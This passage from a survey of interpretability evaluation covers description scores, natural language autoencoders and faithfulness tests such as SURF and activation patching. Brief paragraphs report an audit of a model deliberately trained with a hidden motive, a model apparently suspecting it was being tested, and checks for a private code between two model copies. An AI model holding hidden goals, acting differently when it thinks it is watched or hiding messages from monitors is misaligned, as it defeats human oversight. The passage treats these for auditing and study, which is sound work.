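They tested 18 scores on image and language models and on idealised neurons. Only five passed: F1, IoU, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. AUC, a popular measure of how well a score separates two groups, failed because it barely changed when the description of a rare concept became too broad. Two others were borderline. Correlation passed on a random sample of inputs but failed on a mixture of top-activating and random ones, so the weakness in Bills and colleagues' score was the sampling rather than the correlation.

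These results also change how to interpret older evidence. In Network Dissection, the IoU score used to choose each label passes both checks. But the online workers who accepted 71% of one layer's labels had seen only the patches that activated each neuron most, so their verdicts measured something close to recall and could not reveal whether a label was too broad.

A good score must pass the checks, but passing them is not enough. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also tested the scores on neurons whose meaning they knew, such as the output neuron for each label of a classifier. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88. Cosine similarity came second, but it also changes with a neuron's average activation, which has nothing to do with the description. F1 and IoU reached 0.81, and recall reached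 0.67. Precision reached 0.80 despite failing a check, probably because most of the incorrect descriptions were unrelated to the correct one rather than narrower versions of it.

Generating test inputs from a neuron's description favours descriptions that are too narrow. Suppose a neuron fires on all pets and its description is "cats". If a researcher has a language model write 50 passages about cats, the neuron fires on all 50, and the description looks perfect because none of the passages is about dogs. Such tests can still expose a description that is too broad. Huang and colleagues avoided the bias by also searching existing text for anything else that activated the neuron.

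### Describing the effect on the output

Some features are hard to describe by their inputs but easy to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words related to reputation. The inputs that activated it had no simple pattern, and its ordinary description had a detection score of only 0.6.

They therefore scored some descriptions by intervention. The researchers strengthen a feature while the model writes, then measure how much more likely a second model finds the description after reading the altered text than after reading ordinary text:

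$$S = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{description} \mid \text{altered text}) - \log p(\text{description} \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

If the description "words about reputation" has a probability of 0.01 after ordinary text and 0.04 after altered text, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.4. A strong enough change could make the model repeat a single word, which would be easy to describe whatever the feature meant. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at the same strength, measured by how far the change shifts the model's predictions. Features from a trained SAE scored higher than random ones. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, which suggests that some features that seem meaningless can be explained with a different kind of description.

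*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) generates descriptions from the model's output. One method lists the words that a feature's direction most favours, and the other changes the feature and records which words become more likely. These methods take little compute and are especially useful for steering, and combining them with input-based descriptions worked better than using input-based descriptions alone. However, they can describe a feature only with words or word fragments from the model's vocabulary, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the test of output descriptions fairly noisy.

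Describing what activates a neuron doesn't establish how the neuron affects the model's output. Huang and colleagues recorded neurons' activations while GPT-2 processed one sentence and inserted them while it processed another. One task used sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". If the neurons encoded the location, the model should have named the capital of the country in the first sentence. On most of the tasks, which also involved verb tenses and numbers, neurons whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen neurons. Neurons chosen by measuring which tokens activated them did much better, so the layer contained useful neurons that could not be found from the descriptions.

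### Matching features to human annotations

If people have already labelled the inputs, a researcher can compare features with the labels and skip the written description. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAEs trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. It uses bird photographs with labels such as "striped belly", and everyday scenes with their objects labelled.

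An SAE may split one human concept across several features, so Klotz and colleagues match each label to a group of up to three. They first choose the feature that fits the label best. They then set aside the photographs it fires on and choose the feature that best fits the rest, stopping when the F1 score no longer improves. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly. One feature fires on 50 of them and no other photographs, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A second fires on 40 of the remaining 50 and on 10 other photographs. Together they fire on 90 of the 100 and on 10 others, which raises the F1 to 0.90.

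The group counts as active if any of its features fires. This works when the SAE has split a concept into kinds, such as narrow and broad stripes, but not when it has split the concept into parts. Klotz and colleagues nevertheless give the example of a striped belly split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. That group would also fire on striped wings and plain bellies.

A good match could still depend on something that accompanies the label, such as the background. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute, for example the same bird with a plain belly and then a striped one. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. The features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off:

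$$\text{response score} = \Delta_{\text{added}} - \Delta_{\text{removed}}$$

Each Δ is the share of pairs in which the group switches on minus the share in which it switches off. If "striped" switches on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%, its Δ is 0.35. If "plain" switches on in 10% and off in 30%, its Δ is −0.20. The response score is then 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55. The edits to everyday scenes only removed objects, so only the second term applies.

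The response score fell to nearly zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and the matching score also dropped clearly. Three existing measures did not reliably distinguish trained from untrained SAEs, and one gave the untrained SAE a higher score.

Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. With more features to choose from, it is easier to find some that happen to coincide with a label. For top-k SAEs on bird photographs with CLIP, the match kept improving up to 2,048 features, even after Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score an untrained SAE of the same size gets by chance. The response score peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. But the response of JumpReLU SAEs to the bird edits stayed roughly stable, and one type of SAE did best with 2,048 features on everyday scenes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but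 the largest dictionary they tried had 4,096 features, so their results don't show what size would suit a language model.

### Turning an activation directly into text

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes a whole activation in sentences, without first dividing it into features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy, the *verbalizer* *V*, receives an activation *h* and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the *reconstructor* *R*, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

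$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for text that leads to a better reconstruction. An unmodified model writes nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first train both copies on passages paired with Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be representing internally. This brings the explained variance to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

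The text can be false and the reconstruction still good, because the loss never compares the text with the passage or with the model's computation. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the passage mentions King Jungjong" for every passage about Korean history. The reconstructor can learn to associate this sentence with Korean history and rebuild the activation well, even though most of the passages never mention the king.

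An outside test produced an extreme version of this. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post, describes NLAs for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. For one of them, the researchers replaced the initial guesses with deliberately false ones. After training, this NLA reached an explained variance of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were false. One likely reason it scored so well is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last token correctly, and that token may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. The normal version's claims were also mostly false, and the share that were true fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training. Training did remove irrelevant material. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every initial guess, it disappeared within the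 first 12% of the main training.

Larger models give more accurate text. According to the same post, Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 64% of its claims about a passage's theme, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details. Yet its explained variance was 0.61, lower than that of the much less accurate NLAs for Qwen.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. They also tested whether the two copies had developed a private code, in which the wording carries information that a reader can't see. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its paragraphs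 or translating it into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, which is evidence against such a code.

Some experiments indicate that the text captures things that affect the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was going to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the NLA's text for the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the text to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and it sometimes produced garbled lines. In another experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text made the model more likely to follow the user's instructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the behaviour in this second experiment was fragile and did not seem to recur on the public version of the model.

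The clearest practical result comes from an audit in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. An AI auditor with an NLA identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. This shows that an NLA can help, but the motive may not have come from the activations alone. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it could have used knowledge stored in its own weights.

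Claims about what a model is thinking are much harder to check than claims about the passage. NLA text suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this measure rose and fell as expected when they made tests more or less realistic, or altered the model's activations to strengthen or weaken its suspicion. They treat the percentages as useful only for comparisons, because nobody can observe the model's actual degree of suspicion. The compute required also limits such checks, since an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes.

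Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLA text mainly to suggest explanations that they can test in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA text repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker well before the answer began. The researchers suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

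## Testing whether the explanation is faithful to the model

An explanation can be false even when its concepts are named accurately. For example, "snow" may be a good name for a direction even if the explanation greatly exaggerates how much that direction adds to the "ski slope" score. To find such errors, researchers have to compare the explanation with what the model computes.

### Measuring the gap between the explanation and the model

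Kumar and Ahuja define faithfulness using a *surrogate*, a rule that predicts the model's output from the explanation alone. If *E*(*x*) is the explanation for input *x*, *s* is the surrogate and *d* measures the distance between two outputs, the error over *N* test inputs is

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} d\big(f(g(x)),\; s(E(x))\big)$$

An error of zero means that someone with only the explanation could reproduce the model's output for every test input. In the zebra example, the surrogate is the sum that came to 7. If the model's zebra score is 7.5, the error for that photograph is 0.5.

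The error depends on the surrogate as well as the explanation. A trained neural network used as a surrogate might recover the right output from a poor explanation by performing most of the computation itself. Kumar and Ahuja also found that each new extraction method came with its own test, which makes published scores hard to compare. Most of these tests involve either deleting concepts and measuring how much the output changes, or rebuilding the activation from the concepts and checking whether the output stays the same.

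### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes concepts one at a time, starting with the one with the highest importance score, and records the model's score after each removal. If the importance scores are right, the model's score should fall quickly. In the zebra example, removing grassland first lowers the model's score from 7 to 1, while removing stripes first lowers it only to 6.

A test can delete a concept from the picture or from the activation. ACE's test covers the concept's pixels in grey, and MCD's replaces them with plausible content. CRAFT's test sets the amount of the concept to zero and rebuilds the activation. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures the damage from removing the top concepts (*comprehensiveness*) and how well the model does with only those concepts (*sufficiency*). It compares both results with those for the same number of randomly chosen concepts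 that also contributed positively to the prediction.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, give a formula for removing a concept vector *v* from an activation *h*:

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

This is the smallest change that leaves the activation with no component along *v*, but it can damage other concepts. The activation (4, 5) from earlier contains 5 units of stripes in the direction (0.8, 0.6) and 2 units of grass in the direction (0, 1). Removing only the stripes would leave (0, 2), but the formula gives (−0.96, 1.28). It has removed some of the grass too, and it has made the first neuron negative, which is impossible in a layer that uses ReLU.

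Setting the amount of stripes to zero and rebuilding the activation gives (0, 2), which leaves the grass intact. However, the stripes and grass directions overlap, so (0, 2) still lies 1.2 units along the stripes direction, and a later neuron that measures position along that direction would detect some stripes.

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests because removing a concept may leave traces of it or affect other concepts, and because the altered activation may be one that never occurs in normal use. A network can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar activations, so a large drop in the score might result from the unfamiliar activation rather than the concept's importance. They also cite an attack on heatmap-style explanations in which researchers hid a model's dependence on an undesirable input by changing how the model behaved on unnatural inputs. A company could try something similar to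 pass a deletion test.

A deletion test can replace a concept with its average value, or its value from another input, which usually keeps the activation closer to normal than setting it to zero does. Removing random concepts also does some damage, so the test can use that as a baseline, but the random removals should change the activation by about as much as the real ones. The strongest argument for deletion is that it runs the real model, so it works at any layer and doesn't assume that the concepts' effects are additive.

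Deletion can also miss important concepts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes earlier work in which removing one part of a language model activated backup parts that are normally inactive. The output then changes little, even though the model normally relies on the removed part.

Different deletion measures agree only partly. Li and colleagues compared several on neurons and SAE features from Pythia-70M. The measures differed in whether they removed the concept or increased it slightly, and in how they measured the change in the output. One was too inconsistent to use, and the correlations between the rest averaged about 0.5. Their correlations with measures of readability were 0.0–0.3, which supports treating faithfulness and understandability as separate qualities.

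These measures score a concept by the size of its effect, which is not quite the same as the accuracy of an explanation. An explanation can be correct that grass barely matters to a label, but the concept still gets a low score because removing grass changes little. A better test would compare the measured effect with the importance the explanation assigned to the concept.

### Reconstruction tests

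A reconstruction test rebuilds the activation from the concepts and runs it through the rest of the model. ICE's test measures how often the predicted label stays the same and how much the score for the correct label changes. ConceptSHAP's completeness test is similar but uses a small trained network to rebuild the activation. People who evaluate SAEs often measure how much worse a language model predicts text when it uses the rebuilt activations. Kumar and Ahuja accept this as a way to compare SAEs but say a given loss is hard to interpret on its own.

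A good result shows that the concepts retain the information the model needs for its predictions. It doesn't show that the explanation's importance scores are right, because the test never uses them. Suppose a photograph contains 2 units of stripes and 1 of grassland, each represented by its own neuron, so the activation is (2, 1). An explanation lists both amounts correctly but understates how much stripes matter to the zebra score:

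| | Weights for "zebra" | Zebra score | Weights for "horse" | Horse score | Probability of "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | (3, 1) | 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 | (1, 2) | 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 | 0.95 |
| Explanation | (2, 1) | 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 | (1, 2) | 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 | 0.73 |

The probabilities come from the *softmax* function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The amounts 2 and 1 rebuild the activation exactly, so the explanation does perfectly on a reconstruction test. "Zebra" is also the most likely label under both the model and the explanation. But a reader of the explanation would think that the model gave "zebra" a much lower probability than it did, and that stripes contributed 4 points when they contributed 6.

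### A linear surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja designed their measure, *Surrogate Faithfulness* (SURF), to catch this kind of error. They argue that a surrogate should be as simple as the calculation a reader would do, use every part of the explanation and predict the scores for all labels. If *z<sub>ik</sub>* is the amount of concept *k* in the explanation for label *i*, and *α<sub>ik</sub>* is its importance, SURF predicts the score

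$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, z_{ik}$$

SURF then measures two errors. The *score error* is the average absolute difference between the model's scores and the predicted ones, over all labels and inputs. The *probability error* for one input is half the sum of the differences in probability:

$$\text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$$

The probability error is the share of the probability that the explanation assigns to the wrong labels. In the zebra example, the explanation is off by 2 for one score and 0 for the other, so the score error is 1. The probability error is about 0.22. Kumar and Ahuja use both measures because scores have no fixed scale, and large errors in the scores of unlikely labels can have little effect on the probabilities.

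To compare SURF with earlier tests, they made explanations whose relative quality they knew. They used a ResNet50 image classifier trained on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of things. The perfect explanation took its directions and importance scores directly from the model's last layer. The second kept the directions but used random importance scores, and the third made both random. Each cell shows how often the surrogate agreed with the model's top label, followed by the probability error:

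| Explanation | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 |
| Random importance scores | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
| Everything random | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ICE's test gave a perfect result to an explanation with random importance scores. ConceptSHAP's test gave its best result to the completely random explanation, which shows how well a trained surrogate can perform without useful concepts. The ConceptSHAP test may have failed on the perfect explanation partly because the surrogate was poorly trained, since the initial learning rate of 0.1 is unusually high for the training method.

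SURF ranked the three explanations correctly, but part of this success was guaranteed. The perfect explanation consists of one direction and one importance score per label, taken from the last layer's weights. Kumar and Ahuja note that with these settings their surrogate equals that layer, apart from a constant that they add back, so SURF had to give an error of zero. The check doesn't show that SURF would give a low error to a faithful explanation with a different form, such as one in which two concepts matter only together. The random explanations are better evidence, because they show that the earlier tests miss errors that would mislead a reader.

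The perfect explanation would also be useless to a reader. Its only concept for "zebra" is the direction the model uses to score zebras, so it amounts to saying that the model labeled the image a zebra because it looks like one. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF alongside a measure of interpretability.

### How seven methods performed

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven extraction methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per label. Most were described earlier. CDISCO finds its directions with singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA.

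| Method | Score error | Probability error | Agreement on the top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

An explanation can match the model's top label and still get the probabilities badly wrong. ICE matched the model's label 98.9% of the time, but its explanations assigned 63% of the probability to the wrong labels. The SAE, the best method, misplaced about a fifth of the probability. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP had about as much probability error as the completely random explanation.

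One reason for the large errors is that most of the methods learn each label's concepts only from pictures with that label. The concepts for "zebra" then have to predict a zebra score for pictures of chairs and aeroplanes, which they were never fitted to. The probability of "zebra" also depends on the scores for the other labels, so an explanation that gets those scores badly wrong can't account for the model's confidence, even though someone who asks "why zebra?" may not need it to predict the chair score.

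Another reason could be that SURF treats every importance score as a weight, even if the score was designed to measure something else. CRAFT's scores are Sobol indices, which have no sign and are not shares of the output. If all the predicted scores are too small, the probabilities become nearly even although the top label stays the same. For example, dividing the model's scores of 7 and 4 by ten lowers the probability of "zebra" from 0.95 to 0.57. A fairer test of CRAFT might first rescale its scores by a constant chosen on separate photographs. Rescaling would not change the order in which CRAFT ranked the labels, though, and that order had a correlation of only 0.068 with the model's order. The SAE's correlation was also low, at 0.366.

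The results also vary between models and tasks. On an older classifier, VGG11, the SAE was still the best method, but its probability error rose to 0.567. MCD predicted which attributes a model would assign to celebrities' faces with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for the SAE. When the model estimated people's ages, the SAE's predictions differed from the model's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

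Adding concepts steadily improved the scores of MCD and HU-MCD until they levelled off, but barely improved those of ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO. HU-MCD's developers had reported, from a deletion test, that it was more faithful than MCD. SURF supported this only when both methods used few concepts.

SURF's main limitation is that it applies only to the last layer. At earlier layers, the remaining computation is not linear, so a weighted sum of the concepts could fail even if they were exactly the ones the model uses. The benchmark therefore doesn't apply to SAEs in the middle of language models, or to ICE and CRAFT at earlier layers.

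### Intervening on a concept

An explanation can predict every output correctly and still attribute them to the wrong concepts. Suppose a model's zebra score is three times the amount of stripes plus the amount of grass, and every test photograph contains equal amounts of the two. An explanation that swaps the weights would give the right score for every photograph. Revealing the mistake requires changing one concept without changing the other.

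*Activation patching* does this by copying part of an activation from one input to another, as Huang and colleagues did with neurons to test their descriptions. To test a single direction *v* of length 1, one copies only the position along it from input *A* to input *B*:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

If the output changes as expected, it is tempting to conclude that the model stores the concept along *v*. Makelov and colleagues show that this can be wrong. Suppose the first of two neurons differs between the two inputs, but the rest of the model ignores it. The second neuron can change the output but is zero for both inputs. Let the activations be (2, 0) for *A* and (−2, 0) for *B*, and let *v* point halfway between the two neurons, at about (0.71, 0.71). The positions along *v* are about 1.41 and −1.41, so the patched activation is

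$$(-2, 0) + 2.83 \times (0.71, 0.71) \approx (0, 2)$$

The second neuron was inactive for both inputs, but the patch activates it and changes the output. The direction combines a difference that doesn't affect the output with a pathway that was inactive. Copying the whole activation from *A* would have given (2, 0) and left the output unchanged, so comparing the two patches is a useful check.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real language models. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The researchers used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Such a search can create an effect instead of finding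 one that the model already uses. The same problem could explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

Another possible interpretation is that the layer represents the concept twice, with effects that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that such directions exist in every MLP layer between two parts of the model that pass information about the concept. However, on the same task, they found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of its role in the computation, and they argue that patching there is less likely to mislead.

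Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. They show that the definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it could reject good ones. They attribute the cases found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Even if they are right about the definition, the two-neuron example still shows that a successful patch does not prove that the model normally uses the patched direction.

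Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, provide evidence on how often this happens in practice. They added hidden pathways to four language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but altering an activation could make them active. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell whether a patch had produced the expected answer through a planted pathway. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

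DAS often found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, the more detectable kinds of planted pathway supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of DAS's successes. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed clear signs of relying on unnatural activity. The figure was about 30% in one test on the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, but Liu and Chen had barred DAS from the directions most likely to hold the real signal, so this result doesn't measure how often ordinary studies go wrong. Their check for unnatural activity can also miss a pathway whose neurons all stay within their usual ranges.

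The same experiments bear on the objection that deletion produces unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce such activations, but that they are sometimes harmless because the rest of the model ignores the difference. Measuring how unnatural an activation is doesn't reliably separate the harmless cases from the misleading ones. Liu and Chen tested how often two common distance measures ranked successful interventions that used a planted pathway as more unnatural than those that didn't. On the pronoun task, the measures were right only 21–46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

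Examining what happened later in the model worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention with every later neuron held within its normal range and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This measure ranked the two kinds of success correctly 82–100% of the time when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. On the three larger models, accuracy fell to 39–70% when only the combination of values was unusual. Researchers who use deletion or patching can therefore rule out some but not all misleading results.

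### Changing the input instead

Another way to avoid unnatural activations is to change the concept in the input and let the model compute its own activation. *LIBERTy*, a benchmark by Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), does this for language models that screen CVs, detect diseases or predict workplace violence. A causal model specifies how the concepts affect one another, and a language model writes the text. For example, if education affects experience in the causal model, changing a candidate's education can also change the work history in the new CV. The difference between the screening model's outputs for the two CVs is a reference effect to compare with the explanation.

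Toker and colleagues tested many explanation methods on five models and found substantial room for improvement. The accuracy of the reference effects depends on the quality of the generated texts, because a rewrite meant to change one concept can also change the tone. This kind of test also can't identify which part of the model represents the concept.

We can also test whether a concept's score depends on the right part of an image by altering the image. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) divides a photograph of a retina into small regions and masks different combinations of them. It records how the score for a concept such as "blood vessels" changes, then fits a surrogate that uses the list of masked regions to predict the change. The surrogate consists of many small decision trees, which makes it much more complex than SURF's weighted sum.

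Mollapour and colleagues measure *fidelity* separately from faithfulness. Fidelity is how well the surrogate predicts changes in the concept's score. Faithfulness is the correlation between how heavily one masks the regions relevant to the concept and how much the score changes. If a "blood vessels" score depended only on the dark border of the photograph, a surrogate could predict its changes perfectly even though masking the vessels had no effect.

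In their tests, concepts from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, had the highest fidelity, with the surrogate explaining about 85% of the variation in their scores. Concepts from a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, were more faithful for blood vessels. The researchers didn't test a model that makes diagnoses, so their results show whether the concept scores reflect the image but not whether a diagnosis depends on them.

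### Why valid tests can disagree

Some disagreements between tests come from flaws such as incomplete removal, but others would remain even if every test worked perfectly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is *incompletely specified*. Requiring an explanation to describe the model's behaviour accurately doesn't settle what the explanation means. A list of important inputs could mean that the output depends on them, that they are enough to produce it, or that their scores predict how it will change.

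They illustrate this with a model that gives a score of 20 when four inputs are present. Three explanations assign different importance scores to the inputs, and each explanation is the best by one criterion:

| Explanation | Two most important inputs | Error in predicting the effect of removing each input | Score with only those two inputs | Score without those two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
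| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

Explanation A predicts the effect of each removal exactly. B contains the two inputs that best preserve the score when all others are removed, and C contains the two whose removal lowers the score most. The criteria rank the explanations differently because the inputs interact, so the effect of removing two together is not the sum of their separate effects. All the measurements are correct, so more accurate ones would not settle which explanation is most faithful.

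Shanklin and colleagues show that eight published criteria differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They argue that the explanation's purpose should determine these choices. In the United States, for example, a lender that rejects an application must state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use were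 wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Their analysis covers only explanations that score or select inputs, but much of it also applies to concepts. "Grassland has an importance of 6" could mean that removing grassland would lower the score by 6, or that 6 is grassland's share of a total that includes joint effects. Evaluators also have to choose whether to replace the concept with zero, its average or its value from another photograph. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can therefore rank two lists of concepts in opposite orders, as they can with lists of inputs.

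The eight criteria evaluate an explanation only by the model's outputs for different inputs, so this analysis doesn't cover other disputes about concepts, such as the debate over patching. That debate is about whether a direction belongs to the model's normal computation, and two people could disagree about that even if they agreed on every output. Shanklin and colleagues recognise that people might hold such rival ideas of faithfulness, but they don't include them in the criteria they compare.

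If the right criterion depends on the purpose, a developer could look for a purpose that favours an explanation they already have. Shanklin and colleagues ask for a justification of each choice, which is more convincing if the developer writes it before seeing any results.

### Which test suits which claim

As Joshi and colleagues warn, evidence for one claim may not support a stronger one, so each of the following claims needs its own test:

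| Claim | Suitable test | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The listed concepts and importance scores add up to the output | A linear surrogate such as SURF | Use it only at the last layer and check every label |
| The concepts keep the information the model needs | Rebuild the activation and rerun the model | Compare the full output, not just the top label |
| The output depends on this concept | Remove the concept | Try several kinds of removal and compare them with equally large random changes |
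| These concepts are enough to produce the output | Keep only these concepts | Compare them with the same number of random concepts |
| The model carries the concept along this direction | Patch the direction | Patch the whole activation too, and check for unusual activity in later layers |
| Changing the concept in the input would change the output | Compare inputs that differ in the concept | Check what else the edit changed |
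| The concept's score reflects the right part of the image | Mask different regions | Test separately whether the model's output depends on the concept |

An auditor checking whether a loan model depends on gender could start by comparing its decisions on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, which shows the effect directly. If the decisions differ, removing or patching a "gender" direction can help find where the dependence arises. If removing the direction has no effect, the auditor still can't conclude that the model doesn't depend on gender, because it may also encode gender elsewhere or have a backup pathway.

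## Testing whether people understand the concepts

An explanation can pass every faithfulness test and still be meaningless to its reader. The most direct way to test whether people understand an explanation is to give it to them with a task. Few papers do this, and the tasks vary so much that "participants understood the concepts" can mean anything from giving a high rating to playing better chess. Longo and colleagues list how to evaluate explanations among the field's open questions.

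### What each task can show

The common tasks run from weak evidence to strong:

| Task | What the participant does | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores a concept for clarity | People feel that they understand it |
| Intruder test | Picks the example that doesn't belong with the others | The examples visibly have something in common |
| Description | Names the concept in their own words | Different people see the same thing in it |
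| Matching | Finds the concept in a new example | People can apply it beyond the examples they studied |
| Prediction | Guesses the model's output for a new input | People have learned something about the model |
| Real work | Makes a decision with the explanation's help | The explanation is useful |

A concept could pass the first four tasks even if the model never used it. The prediction and real-work tasks depend on the model's behaviour, but they need careful design. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a participant can ignore the explanation, name the animal in the picture, and still predict the classifier's output correctly about 95% of the time.

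Suppose a participant takes an intruder test with 20 questions and five pictures per question, and gets 9 right. Guessing would give 4 on average, and the probability of guessing 9 or more correctly is

$$\sum_{k=9}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.2^{k}\, 0.8^{20-k} \approx 0.01$$

The participant was probably not guessing, so the examples cohere to some extent. But the result doesn't show whether the model uses the concept, because the participant only compared pictures with one another. It also doesn't show that the concept is easy to see, since the participant got more than half the questions wrong. And if a researcher tests 100 meaningless concepts this way, about one will pass by luck.

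Random guessing is also too low a baseline for people's scores. The study of BERT's neurons found that the examples farthest along a random direction can look alike, so a fairer baseline is the score people get on random directions from the same layer.

### Ratings, intruders and names

The 2019 human studies of ACE became a model for later ones. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six image pieces and asked which piece was conceptually different. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. These scores show that ACE's clusters were coherent, at least after ACE had discarded the pieces farthest from each cluster's centre. Both scores are too close to the maximum to show which set of concepts is clearer.

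In a second experiment, 30 participants chose between four pieces from one concept and four random pieces from the same class. They picked the concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time, but they agreed less about what each concept was. When they then described it in one word, an average of 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". This difference could matter to a developer, because a model that relies on faces will fail on different photographs from one that relies on whole people.

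The difficulty of an intruder test depends on where the intruder comes from. A piece of a zebra is easy to spot among pieces of chain saws. When Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT's sub-concepts on 73 people, they took each intruder from a different concept of the same class, which makes it harder to spot. Every participant judged 15 sets from concepts and 15 from sub-concepts, so a difference in results between the two could not come from one group of people being more observant.

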